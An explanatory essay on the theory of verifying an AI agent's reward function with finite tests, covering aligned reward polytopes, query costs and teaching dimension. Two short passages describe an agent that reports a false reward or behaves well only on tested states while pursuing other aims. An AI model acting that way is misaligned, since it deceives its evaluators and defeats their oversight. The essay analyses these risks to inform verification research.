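# Why finite tests can verify linear reward functions but not neural ones

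## What it means to verify a reward function with a finite test

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world, and the agent tries to make the total of those numbers large over time, so the function represents its goal. Verifying a reward function means using the answers to a limited number of questions to decide whether an agent that pursues it would behave acceptably according to a person's own reward function.

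How much a finite test can establish about a reward function depends mostly on what the tester already knows about the function's form. A few answers can amount to a proof if the reward is a weighted sum of a few known measurements. The same answers establish much less about a large neural network, such as the reward models developers use to train chatbots, and the guarantees they provide are mostly statistical.

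Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) were, to their knowledge, the first to define the problem formally, in *Value Alignment Verification*. They describe the goal as a "driver's test", a short set of questions that a person can put to any robot, whoever built it.

### A robot with a mug of coffee

A household robot carries a mug of coffee from the kitchen to the study. It can go the long way, through two stretches of hallway, or the short way, over a white rug. The kitchen, the two stretches of hallway, the rug and the study are the states. In the kitchen the robot has two actions, turning into the hallway or stepping onto the rug. After that, it can only continue to the study, where the task ends. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action. Here every move succeeds, though a real robot might slip.

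Suppose the owner's reward is −1 for each state with a bare floor (the kitchen and the hallway), −10 for the rug and 20 for the study. Later rewards count for less, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Let γ be 0.9. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and its value V^π(s) is the expected discounted total of rewards from state s onwards. From the kitchen, the route through the hallway has value −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 20 = 11.87, and the route over the rug has value −1 − 9 + 0.81 × 20 = 6.2. The best policy takes the hallway, so its value, written V*, is 11.87 in the kitchen.

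This reward depends on three features of each state, written φ(s): whether it has a bare floor, whether it is the rug, and whether it is the study. The reward is the weighted sum w·φ(s), with weights w = (−1, −10, 20). A reward of this form is called linear. Linear rewards are less restricted than the name suggests because, as Brown and colleagues stress, a feature can itself be a complicated function of the state, even the output of a neural network.

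Now suppose the robot on sale has a reward of its own, which puts the rug at −1 like any other floor. By its own lights the short way is worth 14.3, so it walks over the rug, and the owner loses 11.87 − 6.2 = 5.67. This loss is the robot's regret: the value lost, under the true reward, by following a policy that is optimal for another reward. Brown and colleagues build their definition of alignment on it. A robot with policy π′ is ε-value aligned if

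V*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

where the human's reward determines both values. An owner who tolerates a loss of 6 should accept this robot, and one who tolerates only 5 should not. Exact alignment means ε = 0. The words "every state" carry a lot of weight, because a robot that does well from almost everywhere and badly from one corner of the house does not meet the definition.

A test can pass a misaligned robot, which is a false positive, or fail an aligned one, which is a false negative. Both errors matter, because a test that failed every robot would have no false positives. Brown and colleagues look for the smallest set of questions that keeps the probability of each error below a chosen limit for every robot the test is meant to cover. Verification is exact when ε and the permitted false positive rate are both zero.

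### Why a different reward is not yet misalignment

Brown and colleagues count a robot's reward as exactly aligned only if every policy that is optimal under it is also optimal under the human's reward. The two rewards can still differ, so a test that compared them state by state and failed the robot at the first difference would reject many good robots. For example, if the robot's reward puts the rug at −5, where the owner's has −10, the short way is worth 10.7 under the robot's reward and the hallway is still worth 11.87. The robot takes the hallway, and the owner loses nothing. With the other weights unchanged, the same is true for any rug penalty harsher than −3.7. At exactly −3.7 the two routes tie, and the reward is not aligned because the robot might take the short way, which is not optimal under the owner's reward.

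*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) notes that inferring rewards from behaviour is difficult because a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. Some changes to a reward function preserve the optimal policy in every environment. One is doubling all the rewards. Another, analysed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), assigns each state a potential Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. If the potential is zero once the task has ended, the extra terms along any route cancel until only −Φ of the starting state is left, so all routes from the same state gain or lose the same amount. The paper also proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward can change which policy is optimal in some environment.

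More changes to a reward function preserve the optimal policies when the environment is fixed. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out the full set of these changes. It also separates the ambiguity that a data source leaves about a reward from the ambiguity that an application can tolerate. A tester who only needs good behaviour in one flat can tolerate a good deal of ambiguity, but that tolerance may not hold in another flat. With four stretches of hallway instead of two, the robot with the −5 rug would cross the rug, while the owner would still want it to go round.

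Measuring the distance between rewards does not remove the difficulty. The EPIC distance, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), treats equivalent rewards as identical, and a small distance limits the regret. Yet *STARC* (2023) proves that two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance between them and still rank all policies in the same order, whatever the environment's transitions. The distance can therefore give good evidence of alignment but only poor evidence of misalignment. Brown and colleagues have a similarly one-sided result. If two rewards differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state, a robot that is optimal for one is ε-value aligned with the other. For the coffee robot and a tolerated loss of 6, that allows a difference of 0.3 per state. The robot with the −5 rug exceeds this limit, with a difference of 5, but loses nothing.

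### What the tester asks and assumes

A query is one question put to the system being tested. The tester may ask for a reward value ("what is the rug worth?"), the value of a state or action, an action ("which way do you go from the kitchen?"), or a preference between two trajectories (complete courses of events). Action queries are the easiest to use on a robot whose inner workings are hidden, but they give the least information. A robot that chooses its direction in the kitchen by tossing a coin gives the right answer ten times in a row with probability 1/1024. More questions lower that probability but never bring it to zero, and from this Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can exactly verify an arbitrary policy.

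A tester can learn more by assuming that the agent is rational, meaning that it takes only actions that are optimal under its own reward function. The agent's behaviour is then evidence about its reward function, which in turn helps predict its behaviour in situations the tester never tried. This assumption is still weak on its own, because a robot whose reward is zero everywhere counts as rational whatever it does. Even a rational robot may therefore take the correct action by accident. If the robot strictly prefers the hallway, however, its reward cannot be zero everywhere.

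A tester also needs a hypothesis class, which is the set of reward functions the tested system might have, as far as the tester knows. Examples are all weighted sums of bare floor, rug and study, or every function a certain neural network can compute. Without some such limit, a reward function could match the owner's on every state in the test and take any values elsewhere. Similarly, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports that finite observations cannot in general certify alignment over an unbounded range of inputs, but that restricted systems may still be easy to check. Linear rewards over known features are the best-understood restricted case.

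### Verifying without learning

Verifying a reward function takes less information than learning it. Reward learning tries to find out what the reward function is, while a verifier already has a target reward and only needs to know whether the robot is aligned with it. Suppose the coffee robot's tester knows the three features but none of the robot's weights. Learning the weights takes three reward queries, one for each kind of state. Verifying alignment takes one preference query, because the robot has a choice only in the kitchen. If it strictly prefers the hallway trajectory, it is aligned in this flat. Infinitely many weightings fit that answer, so the tester still doesn't know how much weight the robot gives the rug.

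A verifier can always learn the reward itself and compare the result with the function being checked. Theorists have studied a related problem, testing whether an unknown yes-or-no function belongs to a given family. For that problem, *On active and passive testing* (2013) notes that testing takes at most about as many queries as learning, plus a few for a final check. The harder question, which *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) poses for machine learning in general, is whether one can check a learner's result with far less work than running the learner again. Sometimes one can, as when a learner proposes a yes-or-no function and a verifier checks it on random examples. *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (2024) notes that the number of examples this takes depends on the error one tolerates and not on the size of the problem.

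Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can build any test environment needs two queries to verify ε-value alignment across all environments that share the same states and reward. The best-known method of learning the reward in that setting needs a number of queries that grows with the logarithm of the number of states. This comparison makes verification look a little easier than it is, because each query returns the robot's entire policy, an answer for every state.

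### Three guarantees

Saying that a reward function has "passed its tests" can mean at least three things, and distinguishing them makes the rest of the subject much easier to follow.

A test verifies a reward function exactly if no misaligned member of the hypothesis class can pass it. The single preference query about the hallway is an example. The tester chooses the questions deliberately, and the conclusion is certain and holds in every state. For linear rewards, the proof checks that the robot's weights lie on the right side of a set of dividing planes. The number of questions depends on the kind of query and on the class, particularly its number of features. With direct reward queries, one question per feature is enough. The conclusion also depends on the class containing the robot's actual reward function. If that reward has a fourth term, say for staying away from the cat, the robot's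 answer about two cat-free trajectories doesn't prove anything about what it will do tomorrow morning with the cat asleep in the hallway.

A uniform bound covers every member of a class at once, but it limits only average error and allows a small chance of being wrong. Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 candidate reward functions, and the owner says which is better in each of 500 randomly drawn pairs of household situations. A bound in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, then guarantees with 95% confidence that every candidate that agrees with the owner on all 500 pairs will misjudge at most about 2% of new pairs from the same source. The manufacturer may pick any of these candidates, for any reason, and the bound still holds. It depends on the number of examples, the confidence level and the size of the class.

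The size of the class matters because a larger class is more likely to contain a candidate that passes by luck. A candidate that judges pairs by tossing a coin has a 1 in 1024 chance of getting ten right, but among 1,000 such candidates, about one is expected to do so. For infinite classes, a measure of complexity replaces the number of candidates. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves a bound of this type for reward models trained on human preferences. For neural reward models, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) bounds the regret in terms of the number of comparisons, the smoothness of the true reward and the dimension of the input. This bound shrinks more slowly when the dimension is higher.

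A held-out estimate concerns one reward function, fixed before the test begins. Once the manufacturer has chosen its model, the owner judges 2,000 fresh random pairs, and the model gets 60 of them wrong, or 3%. The standard bound, which Gorriz (2026) rederives in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, puts the true error rate below 6% with 95% confidence. The calculation uses only the measured error, the number of pairs and the confidence level, so the bound is the same whether the model has three weights or a hundred billion. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) make the same point in *Alignment via Generalization* about their own evaluation method, which needs no limit on the complexity of the class. But the estimate covers only that one model. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, the measured error of any single fixed model is probably close to the truth, but in a large collection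 one badly misjudged model is enough to mislead whoever picks the best score.

Both statistical guarantees are about averages over the source of the examples, while ε-value alignment is about every state. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a driving model that can beat another on average by imitating human drivers slightly better on wide, empty roads, while being catastrophically worse at rare hazards. Similarly, the coffee robot's 3% could be scattered harmlessly over the house, or it could consist of every pair that involves the rug.

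## How the guarantee works for linear rewards over known features

An exactly aligned robot makes no suboptimal choice in any state, so an exact test must cover every choice the robot could face. Brown and colleagues do this for linear rewards by turning each choice into an inequality on the robot's weights. A robot whose weights satisfy all the inequalities is aligned, and the tester can often discard many of them before asking the robot anything.

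### From routes to inequalities

The method starts from expected feature counts, written Φ. For an action a, Φ_a lists how much of each feature the robot should expect to meet, with later amounts discounted, if it takes a now and then follows the human's best policy. In the flat with the white rug, a robot that turns into the hallway crosses three stretches of bare floor (the kitchen and two of hallway), which come to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 after discounting, and then reaches the study, which counts 0.729. With the features in the order floor, rug, study, Φ_hallway = (2.71, 0, 0.729). If the robot steps onto the rug instead, Φ_rug = (1, 0.9, 0.81).

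Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of an action is the same weighted sum of its feature counts, w·Φ_a. The hallway's value therefore exceeds the rug's by w·(Φ_hallway − Φ_rug) = w·(1.71, −0.9, −0.081). With the owner's weights, (−1, −10, 20), this difference is 5.67, which is the regret from the earlier calculation. The robot on sale gives the rug a weight of −1 instead of −10, which makes the difference −2.43, so that robot takes the rug.

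*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) explains how to compute these counts in larger environments. The count for a state and action equals the features of the state plus γ times the expected count from the next state onwards. This gives one linear equation for each unknown, and a computer can solve them together. The tester can do all of this without the robot, but has to know the transition function and the human's best policy. Finding that policy is the only full reinforcement learning problem in the procedure.

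An example with two features is small enough to draw. A delivery robot at a bridge can take either of two routes to the same place, and discounting plays no part. Route a has three stretches of road and no grass, so its feature counts are (3, 0). Route b has one of each, (1, 1). The human's weights are (−1, −5), which makes route a worth −3 and route b worth −6. Route a is optimal. Writing w′ for the robot's weights, the test at the bridge is

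w′·(Φ_a − Φ_b) = w′·(2, −1) > 0.

A robot with weights (−1, −3) scores −2 + 3 = 1 and passes. A robot with weights (−1, −1) scores −2 + 1 = −1 and fails, because it penalizes grass and road equally and so takes the route with fewer stretches. The passing robot's grass penalty is also wrong, at −3 instead of −5, but this error never changes its route.

If the road weight is plotted on one axis and the grass weight on the other, the test corresponds to a straight line through the origin that separates the weights that pass from those that fail. Doubling a robot's weights moves it further from the origin but never across the line, so its result stays the same. It should, because doubling a reward never changes behaviour. A robot with weights of (1, 0) passes because it still takes route a, even though it gains reward from every stretch of road, where the human loses reward.

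### The aligned reward polytope

Most environments offer more than one choice. Suppose the same map has a barn, where the robot can take two stretches of road, (2, 0), or one of road and one of grass, (1, 1). It also has a mill, where the options are (4, 0) and (1, 2). The human prefers the road at both places. The barn contributes the difference (1, −1) and the mill contributes (3, −2). Brown and colleagues stack all such differences, one for each pair of an optimal and a suboptimal action in each state, as the rows of a matrix Δ:

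| Place | Road | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 2 | −1 |
| Barn | 1 | −1 |
| Mill | 3 | −2 |

The robot passes the test if every row of Δ, multiplied by the robot's weights w′, gives a positive number, written Δw′ > 0. The weights that pass form the aligned reward polytope, a region with flat sides. Every reward in this region leads only to policies that are also optimal under the human's reward. With two features, the region is a wedge with its point at the origin.

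The mill's row is the sum of the other two. If a robot's weights give positive numbers at the bridge and the barn, they also give a positive number at the mill, so the tester can delete the mill's row without weakening the test. The tester has to keep both the bridge and barn rows, because weights of (−1, −1.5) satisfy the barn's inequality but not the bridge's, and weights of (1, 1.5) satisfy the bridge's but not the barn's.

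In larger problems nobody can spot these sums by eye, so the tester uses linear programming, a standard way of finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. For each row, the tester finds the smallest result that row can have when the weights satisfy all the other rows and stay within some size limit. If that result is not negative, the row is redundant.

The reduction can be large. A 9 × 9 grid with four actions and one best action per cell produces 81 × 3 = 243 inequalities. In 20 random grids of that size with eight features, Brown and Niekum found that an average of about 17 states, each paired with its best action, covered all the inequalities left after linear programming. They used the grids to study teaching by demonstration, but the inequalities come from the same feature counts.

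Every row belongs to one map, though, so a pass need not carry over to other maps.

### Why the inequalities have to be strict

Two decades earlier, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* had described a very similar region, the consistent reward set, which contains all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. For linear rewards, it has nearly the same inequalities, but with "at least zero" in place of "greater than zero". Testing whether the robot's reward belongs to this set is too weak for verification.

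For example, the reward that is zero everywhere gives zero on every row, so it belongs to every policy's consistent reward set, yet it permits any behaviour.

Ng and Russell knew about this problem. Because they were inferring a reward from behaviour, they could choose among the candidates, and they proposed picking one that separates the observed policy as clearly as possible from the alternatives. A verifier can't choose, because the robot already has a reward. It also isn't enough for the verifier to rule out rewards that are the same in every state, as Brown and Niekum do when they teach a learner. The strict inequality also excludes weights such as (−1, −2), which give a reward that varies between states but make both routes at the bridge worth −3. A robot with these weights might take either route, and the human loses 3 if it takes the grass.

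The consistent reward set is also too demanding in one respect. If the human is indifferent between two actions and the policy sometimes takes each, the inequalities hold in both directions, so the robot's reward must value them equally too. An owner who considers two hallways equally good has no reason to require the robot to be indifferent between them. Brown and colleagues compare optimal actions only with suboptimal ones, so the robot may prefer any of the actions that are tied for best under the human's reward.

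### Why passing proves alignment

Lemma 1 of *Value Alignment Verification* shows that weights inside the polytope are aligned. The argument is simplest when the human has a single best action in every state. Let π* be the policy that always takes that action, and suppose the robot's weights w′ satisfy Δw′ > 0.

The number w′·Φ_a is the value, under the robot's reward, of taking action a once and then following π*. Each inequality therefore means that departing from π* for one step and then returning to it would give the robot less value under that reward. A policy is optimal if no such one-step departure improves on it in any state, which is a basic result in dynamic programming. So π* is optimal under the robot's reward as well as under the human's.

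Because the inequalities are strict, no other policy is equally good for the robot. A policy that departs from π* in any state, even occasionally, is worse for the robot in that state. So π* is the robot's only optimal policy, and a rational robot follows it and loses nothing under the human's reward.

Conversely, an aligned robot satisfies every inequality. If its reward is aligned, π* must be its only optimal policy, and any one-step departure from π* that didn't reduce expected return would give it a second one. With one best action per state, the test therefore has no false positives or false negatives.

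Ties in the human's policy need more care, because Φ depends on what happens after the first action. Suppose the human's weights are still (−1, −5), and a robot at a gate can take nine stretches of road to its destination or go to a fork. From the fork, it can take ten stretches of road or two of grass. The human values both of these routes at −10, so the human prefers the nine stretches of road, at −9. If the tester assumes that the robot would take the road from the fork, the difference is (9, 0) − (10, 0) = (−1, 0), and a robot with weights (−1, −4) passes. But this robot values the grass at −8, so it will go to the fork and cross the grass, which is worth 1 less to the human than the nine stretches of road.

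A tester can close this gap by requiring the inequality to hold for every way of breaking the human's ties. With the grass as the continuation, the difference is (9, −2), so the robot scores −1 and fails. Passing this stricter test proves alignment, but some aligned robots can fail it because it checks continuations they would never choose.

### What each kind of query costs

The polytope depends only on the human's reward and the environment. The tester still has to find out whether the robot's weights lie inside it, and how much work this takes depends on what the tester can ask. In Theorem 1, Brown and colleagues cover four kinds of query. In the table, k is the number of features and d_max is the largest number of different states that one action can lead to.

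| Query | Number needed | Where known, shared features come in | Where rationality comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights themselves | 1 | The robot's weights must refer to the human's features | In going from weights to behaviour |
| The reward of a state | At most k | The tester also uses the features to solve for the weights | In going from weights to behaviour |
| The value of a state or action | At most k(d_max + 1) | The tester also uses the features to solve for the weights | Also in the answers, which must be values under the robot's best policy |
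| A preference between two trajectories | One per remaining row, if suitable trajectories exist | The features turn each answer into an inequality | In going from weights to behaviour |

If the robot's designers provide the weights, the tester only has to multiply them by Δ. The delivery robot's two weights are enough to complete the test for the bridge, the barn and the mill.

A reward query returns w′·φ(s) for one state, giving one linear equation in k unknowns. The tester picks k states whose features are linearly independent (no state's features are a weighted sum of the others') and solves for the weights. For the delivery robot, querying one stretch of road and one of grass is enough, however many fields the map contains. If the environment has fewer than k linearly independent states, fewer queries are enough, because whatever remains unknown about the weights doesn't affect any reward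 there.

Value queries take an extra step. The value of an action is the reward of the current state plus γ times the expected value of the next state, so the tester can recover the reward by subtracting the second term. Suppose the coffee robot reports that being on the rug is worth 17 and being in the study is worth 20. With γ = 0.9, the rug's reward is 17 − 0.9 × 20 = −1, and the tester has caught the fault. This took two queries because the rug leads to only one place. If a move from the rug could end in any of four places, the tester would need five queries, one for the rug and one for each place, and would also need to know the probability of each place. Doing this for k states gives the bound k(d_max + 1).

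A preference query gives an inequality instead of an equation. If the robot prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, its weights satisfy w′·(Φ_A − Φ_B) > 0, which has the same form as the constraint from a row of Δ. The tester can ask directly about the two routes at the bridge and the barn, and two correct answers prove alignment for the whole map. When actions have random outcomes, a row of Δ is an average over many possible trajectories, so it may not match any single pair. The tester then needs comparisons whose inequalities together imply the constraint from every row.

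Theorem 1's account of preference queries also uses a logarithmic count, which should be treated with some caution. The count comes from a paper on learning rewards, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), where it describes how quickly random preferences shrink the volume of weights that are still possible. Removing x% of the volume takes log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) random inequalities, or about seven for 99% and ten for 99.9%. According to the same paper, sampling such random inequalities on the true reward is infeasible in practice.

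Narrowing the robot's possible weights to a small volume does not prove that it is aligned. A robot with weights (−1, −2.01) is aligned at the bridge but one with (−1, −1.99) is not, and a tester could rule out 99.9% of the possibilities and still have both left. Exact verification requires all the remaining weights to lie inside the polytope, and the number of questions this takes depends on how close the robot's weights are to the polytope's edge.

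Brown and Niekum found a related problem when comparing two ways of choosing demonstrations. An earlier method added demonstrations to shrink the estimated volume of possible rewards. With ten million sample points, it stopped after an average of 8.45 state-action pairs, and learners given those demonstrations made errors in 18.6% of states. Choosing demonstrations to cover every remaining inequality took 17.16 pairs and reduced the errors to 0.67%. Brown and Niekum attribute the volume method's poor result to the difficulty of estimating volumes, but also point out that a small volume does not guarantee a small loss.

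All four kinds of query depend on the robot's answers describing the reward it will act on. A robot could report weights of (−1, −5) but drive by (−1, −1). *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a theorem about systems that adapt their behaviour to the evaluation in this way. Passing a finite behavioural test then does not distinguish aligned systems from others, because a system with different aims can produce the same answers. For a linear reward, inspecting the weights directly would avoid this problem if the tester could be sure the robot was using those weights.

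### When the tester sees only actions

Many robots are black boxes. The tester can put the robot in a situation and watch what it does, but cannot ask about its rewards, values or preferences. If the tester also cannot assume the robot is rational, Brown and colleagues' impossibility result applies, as in the example of the robot that tossed a coin in the kitchen.

Any finite test that passes aligned robots can also pass a misaligned one. Suppose an aligned robot always takes the hallway. A useful test has to pass it, so the test must accept a record with no mistakes. A second robot also takes the hallway, except that in the kitchen it steps onto the rug with some small probability δ. This robot is misaligned, because exact alignment allows no loss. If the tester watches it leave the kitchen n times, the robot produces the same perfect record with probability (1 − δ)^n. If δ is one in a thousand,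 it gets through 1,000 trials without a mistake about 37% of the time.

Asking more questions doesn't fix the test, because for any number of questions n there is a δ small enough to make a false positive almost certain. Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help either, since the two robots may have given identical answers so far.

The proof depends heavily on the requirement of exactness. The second robot's regret in the kitchen is only 5.67δ, so an owner who can tolerate a loss of 0.1 doesn't need to rule out every δ. A robot that loses more than 0.1 has less than a 5% chance of making 169 correct choices in a row. This gives the owner a practical test for the kitchen, though not certainty. In an environment with thousands of choices, the tester would have to repeat this process for each choice or assume some link between states.

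If the robot's policy were deterministic and depended only on the current state, a black-box tester could learn all of it by asking one question per state. Deterministic agents with memory are much harder to test. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a lower bound for checking whether a deterministic agent that requests programs to run will ever request one from a dangerous class. If the agent sees its last L observations and each can take B + 1 values, any black-box verifier that is right about every such agent needs at least (B + 1)^L + L − 1 calls. For ten observations with ten possible values each, that is more than ten billion calls.

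The proof uses a de Bruijn sequence, which contains every possible string of L observations exactly once. If a verifier makes fewer calls than the bound, some safe agent and some unsafe agent will receive the same verdict. A verifier that can simulate the whole system has an easier task in this setting, because the simulation must eventually halt or return to an earlier configuration, and either event is a checkable certificate of safety.

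If we assume the robot is rational, its choices in one state again give some information about its choices in others. Brown and colleagues use this assumption in three heuristics for selecting a few states to test. The tester asks the robot what it would do in each state, and the robot passes if all its answers are optimal for the human. An exactly aligned robot always passes because any action it might choose is optimal for the human. The only possible errors are therefore false positives, where a misaligned robot passes.

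One heuristic is to test the robot in critical states, where the best action is much better than the average action, because mistakes there lose a lot of reward. This can miss errors on the road-and-grass map, where the choice with the most reward at stake is easy to get right. The best route beats the average of the two by 1.5 at the bridge, 2 at the barn and 3.5 at the mill, so a tester who sets the threshold at 3 asks only about the mill. A robot with weights (−1, −1.8) passes by taking the road there, because it values the road at −4 and the grassy route at −4.6. At the bridge, the same robot takes the grass, and the human loses 3.

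Another heuristic is to remove the redundant rows from the matrix Δ and ask only about the states whose rows remain. In this example, those states are the bridge and the barn, so the tester catches the robot that passed at the mill.

The remaining heuristic borrows an algorithm from Brown and Niekum called Set Cover Optimal Teaching, which looks for a small set of demonstrations that would teach a learner the human's policy. It repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most inequalities not yet covered, and the tester asks the robot for its actions along the chosen demonstrations. Some demonstrations are much more informative than others. In one of Brown and Niekum's examples, a grid of six white and grey cells, one demonstration doesn't rule out that the two colours have the same weight. Another starts from the top right corner, where the best route has to avoid a grey cell, and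 it reveals as much about the weights as the full policy could.

Even with well-chosen states, the robot's answers prove less than the corresponding rows of Δ. A robot with weights (−1, −2) is indifferent at the bridge and may give the right answer by luck. The rows also assume that the robot will follow the human's policy after its first action, but a real robot chooses that action based on what it plans to do itself. It may take the correct turning because it plans to act against the human's wishes later, in a state the tester left out.

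### The experiments

Brown and colleagues first illustrate the exact test on a small gridworld, a map of square cells that the robot crosses one step at a time. The map is an island surrounded by water, and the human wants the robot to reach a goal without getting wet. Two preference queries are enough for the test. One checks that the robot prefers finishing at the goal to wandering over more land, and the other checks that it prefers crossing land to crossing water.

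They also tested the action-query heuristics on gridworlds, where a computer can compute the correct verdict for every robot and count the errors. A later replication, *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, reports high accuracy and low false positive rates there too. None of the heuristics comes with a proof, so one could not expect their false positive rates to be zero.

The driving experiment also drops the assumption that the human can write down a reward function. Few drivers could say how many points a metre of distance from the next car is worth, but most could watch two short drives and say which they preferred. The tester therefore builds the test from these preferences. Each one gives an inequality on the reward weights, whose coefficients are the differences between the two drives' feature counts. A robot passes if its weights satisfy the inequalities that the tester keeps.

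To choose which drives to compare, Brown and colleagues used a method from *Asking Easy Questions* (2019). It picks the question whose answer should provide the most information about the person's weights, while accounting for how hard the question is to answer. An older method, which aimed to remove as much of the volume of candidate weights as possible, could even rate comparing a drive with itself as an ideal question. In simulations that included a driving task, the information-based questions led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on, and to faster learning. Avoiding wrong answers matters even more for a verification test than for learning, because each answer may become a condition that every robot has to meet.

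The tester elicited 100 questions in the simulator and then dropped those that were unreliable or redundant. One of the resulting tests kept six questions and classified every robot in the evaluation correctly. A test this small is consistent with the theory, in which a few inequalities often imply all the others. But the inequalities came from a limited set of comparisons, not a complete list of the choices a car might face, so Lemma 1 does not guarantee that the test would classify other robots correctly.

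Brown and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which real people supplied the preferences. The share of robots the test judged correctly fell to 72%. The pilot was too small to show how well a more careful version would do, but the exact method has little protection against human error. One wrong label reverses an inequality, so a robot that shares the person's values perfectly will fail. Someone with a 98% chance of answering each question correctly has only about an 89% chance of getting all six right.

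## How many questions a hypothesis class demands

The length of a test depends on the hypothesis class, which is the set of rewards the robot might have, as well as on the reward the tester hopes to find. Suppose an owner knows exactly what each of the 1,000 tiles on a floor is worth and wants to check that a robot values them the same way. If the robot comes from a shop that sells only two models, one question about a tile they value differently shows which model it is. If the robot's reward is a weighted sum of three known features, three reward queries are enough, as the previous section explained. If the robot could value each tile in any way, the owner has to ask about all 1,000.

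### A rival for every tile

To see why an unrestricted class requires so many questions, suppose that for each tile the class contains a reward function that matches the owner's on the other 999 tiles but adds a large bonus to this one. A robot with that reward function walks to the bonus tile and stays there, so it is misaligned.

Suppose a tester asks for the rewards of 999 tiles and every answer is correct. The robot may share the owner's reward, or it may have the rival whose bonus is on the tile the tester skipped. Both rewards give the same 999 answers, so the test can't distinguish them. An exact test therefore has to cover every tile. The same proof works for any target and any number N of states, as long as the class contains, for each state, a misaligned reward that differs from the target only at that state. A later section shows how to build such rivals from a few artificial neurons.

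As with black-box robots, choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help. Choosing at random doesn't help much, since a tester who asks about 900 random tiles still misses any particular rival 10% of the time. If there are infinitely many states, as when the robot can stand at any point in the room, no finite number of reward queries is enough.

A single question can concern many states, though. If the robot compares two long walks, its answer depends on every tile along both, and a large enough bonus on one of those tiles could change it. The answer to an action query can depend even on a tile across the room, because a rational robot that favours that tile will already be heading for it. The proof only rules out tests in which some tile affects none of the answers.

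### Teaching dimension

Learning theorists met the same problem from the teacher's side. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, consider a teacher who wants to convey a yes-or-no function to a learner who knows only the class it comes from. A teaching sequence for a function is a list of examples with their correct labels that no other member of the class fits. Some functions need longer lists than others. The teaching dimension of a class H is the length of the list for its hardest member:

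TD(H) = the maximum, over all h in H, of the length of h's shortest teaching sequence.

A tester can use the same list. Brown and colleagues explain that a teacher provides examples with their answers, while a tester provides the examples and asks for the answers. If the robot's answers match every label in the target's teaching sequence, its reward can only be the target. So TD(H) questions are always enough to verify a target in H exactly. The definition also works for numerical answers, in which case linear rewards with k features have a teaching dimension of at most k. A tester of alignment may need fewer questions, because some rival rewards are harmless, like the coffee robot's, which assigned −5 to the rug.

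For a finite class, |H| − 1 questions are always enough, because each rival differs from the target on at least one question and the tester can pick one such question per rival. Goldman and Kearns also show that a tester sometimes needs that many. In their example, one function labels every instance positive, and each of the others labels exactly one instance negative. As with the tiled floor, each question rules out only one rival, so the teaching sequence for the all-positive function must contain every instance. Lee, Servedio and Wan, in *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case*, give the same example with the labels reversed. They remark that many interesting classes include these functions, and so have a teaching dimension equal to the number of instances.

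Every other member of these classes is easy to identify. If the robot's reward is supposed to have a bonus on tile 7 and nowhere else, one question about tile 7 is enough, because no other member of the class has a bonus there. Goldman and Kearns prove more generally that if a class has teaching dimension |H| − k or more, removing one well-chosen member lowers the teaching dimension to k or less. In the tile example, removing the reward with no bonus lowers it from 1,000 to 1. This doesn't help a safety tester much, because that harmless reward is the one the tester hopes to find.

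### When halving works

Verification can take fewer questions than the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is how people often expect the number to grow. Suppose a robot regards a room as warm enough above some temperature, and its cut-off is one of 1,024 possible values. A learner can start in the middle and find the cut-off in ten questions, because each answer eliminates half of the remaining candidates. A verifier already knows the correct cut-off, so it needs only two questions, one just below that value and one just above it.

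Goldman and Kearns prove that the teaching dimension of a class closed under exclusive-or is at most logarithmic in the size of the class. A class is closed under exclusive-or if, for any two functions in it, it also contains the function that answers yes exactly where they disagree. Such a class behaves like a set of linear rewards whose weights are all 0 or 1. If it has 2^k members, k well-chosen answers determine all the rest, for much the same reason that k reward queries determine k weights.

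The tile class has 1,001 members. About ten questions would be enough if each one halved the class, but a question about a tile separates only one member from the other thousand. A learner who keeps hearing that there is no bonus therefore makes very slow progress, and so does a verifier.

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) introduces a measure of this difficulty called the star number. A star set consists of s questions, a central function, and s rivals. Each rival disagrees with the central function on exactly one of the questions, and no two rivals disagree with it on the same one. The star number is the largest s for which the class contains a star set, or infinity if there is no largest. The 1,000 tiles form a star set around the owner's reward. Cut-offs on a line have a star number of 2, with one question on each side of the central cut-off. A star set can't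 include two questions on the same side, because a rival that disagrees about the farther one must also disagree about the nearer one.

A small change to a class can greatly change its star number. If the robot says yes inside some interval of temperatures and no outside it, the star number is infinite, because a very narrow interval can isolate any one point from all the others. The star number is also infinite for straight lines that divide a plane into yes and no, because a line can separate each point on a circle from the rest, however many points are placed there. But Hanneke and Yang show that if every interval within a range of length 1 must be at least w wide, the star number is roughly 2/w. For w = 0.1, it is between 20 and 22. It would therefore help a tester a great deal to have a guarantee that the robot doesn't behave unusually in only a very narrow range of cases.

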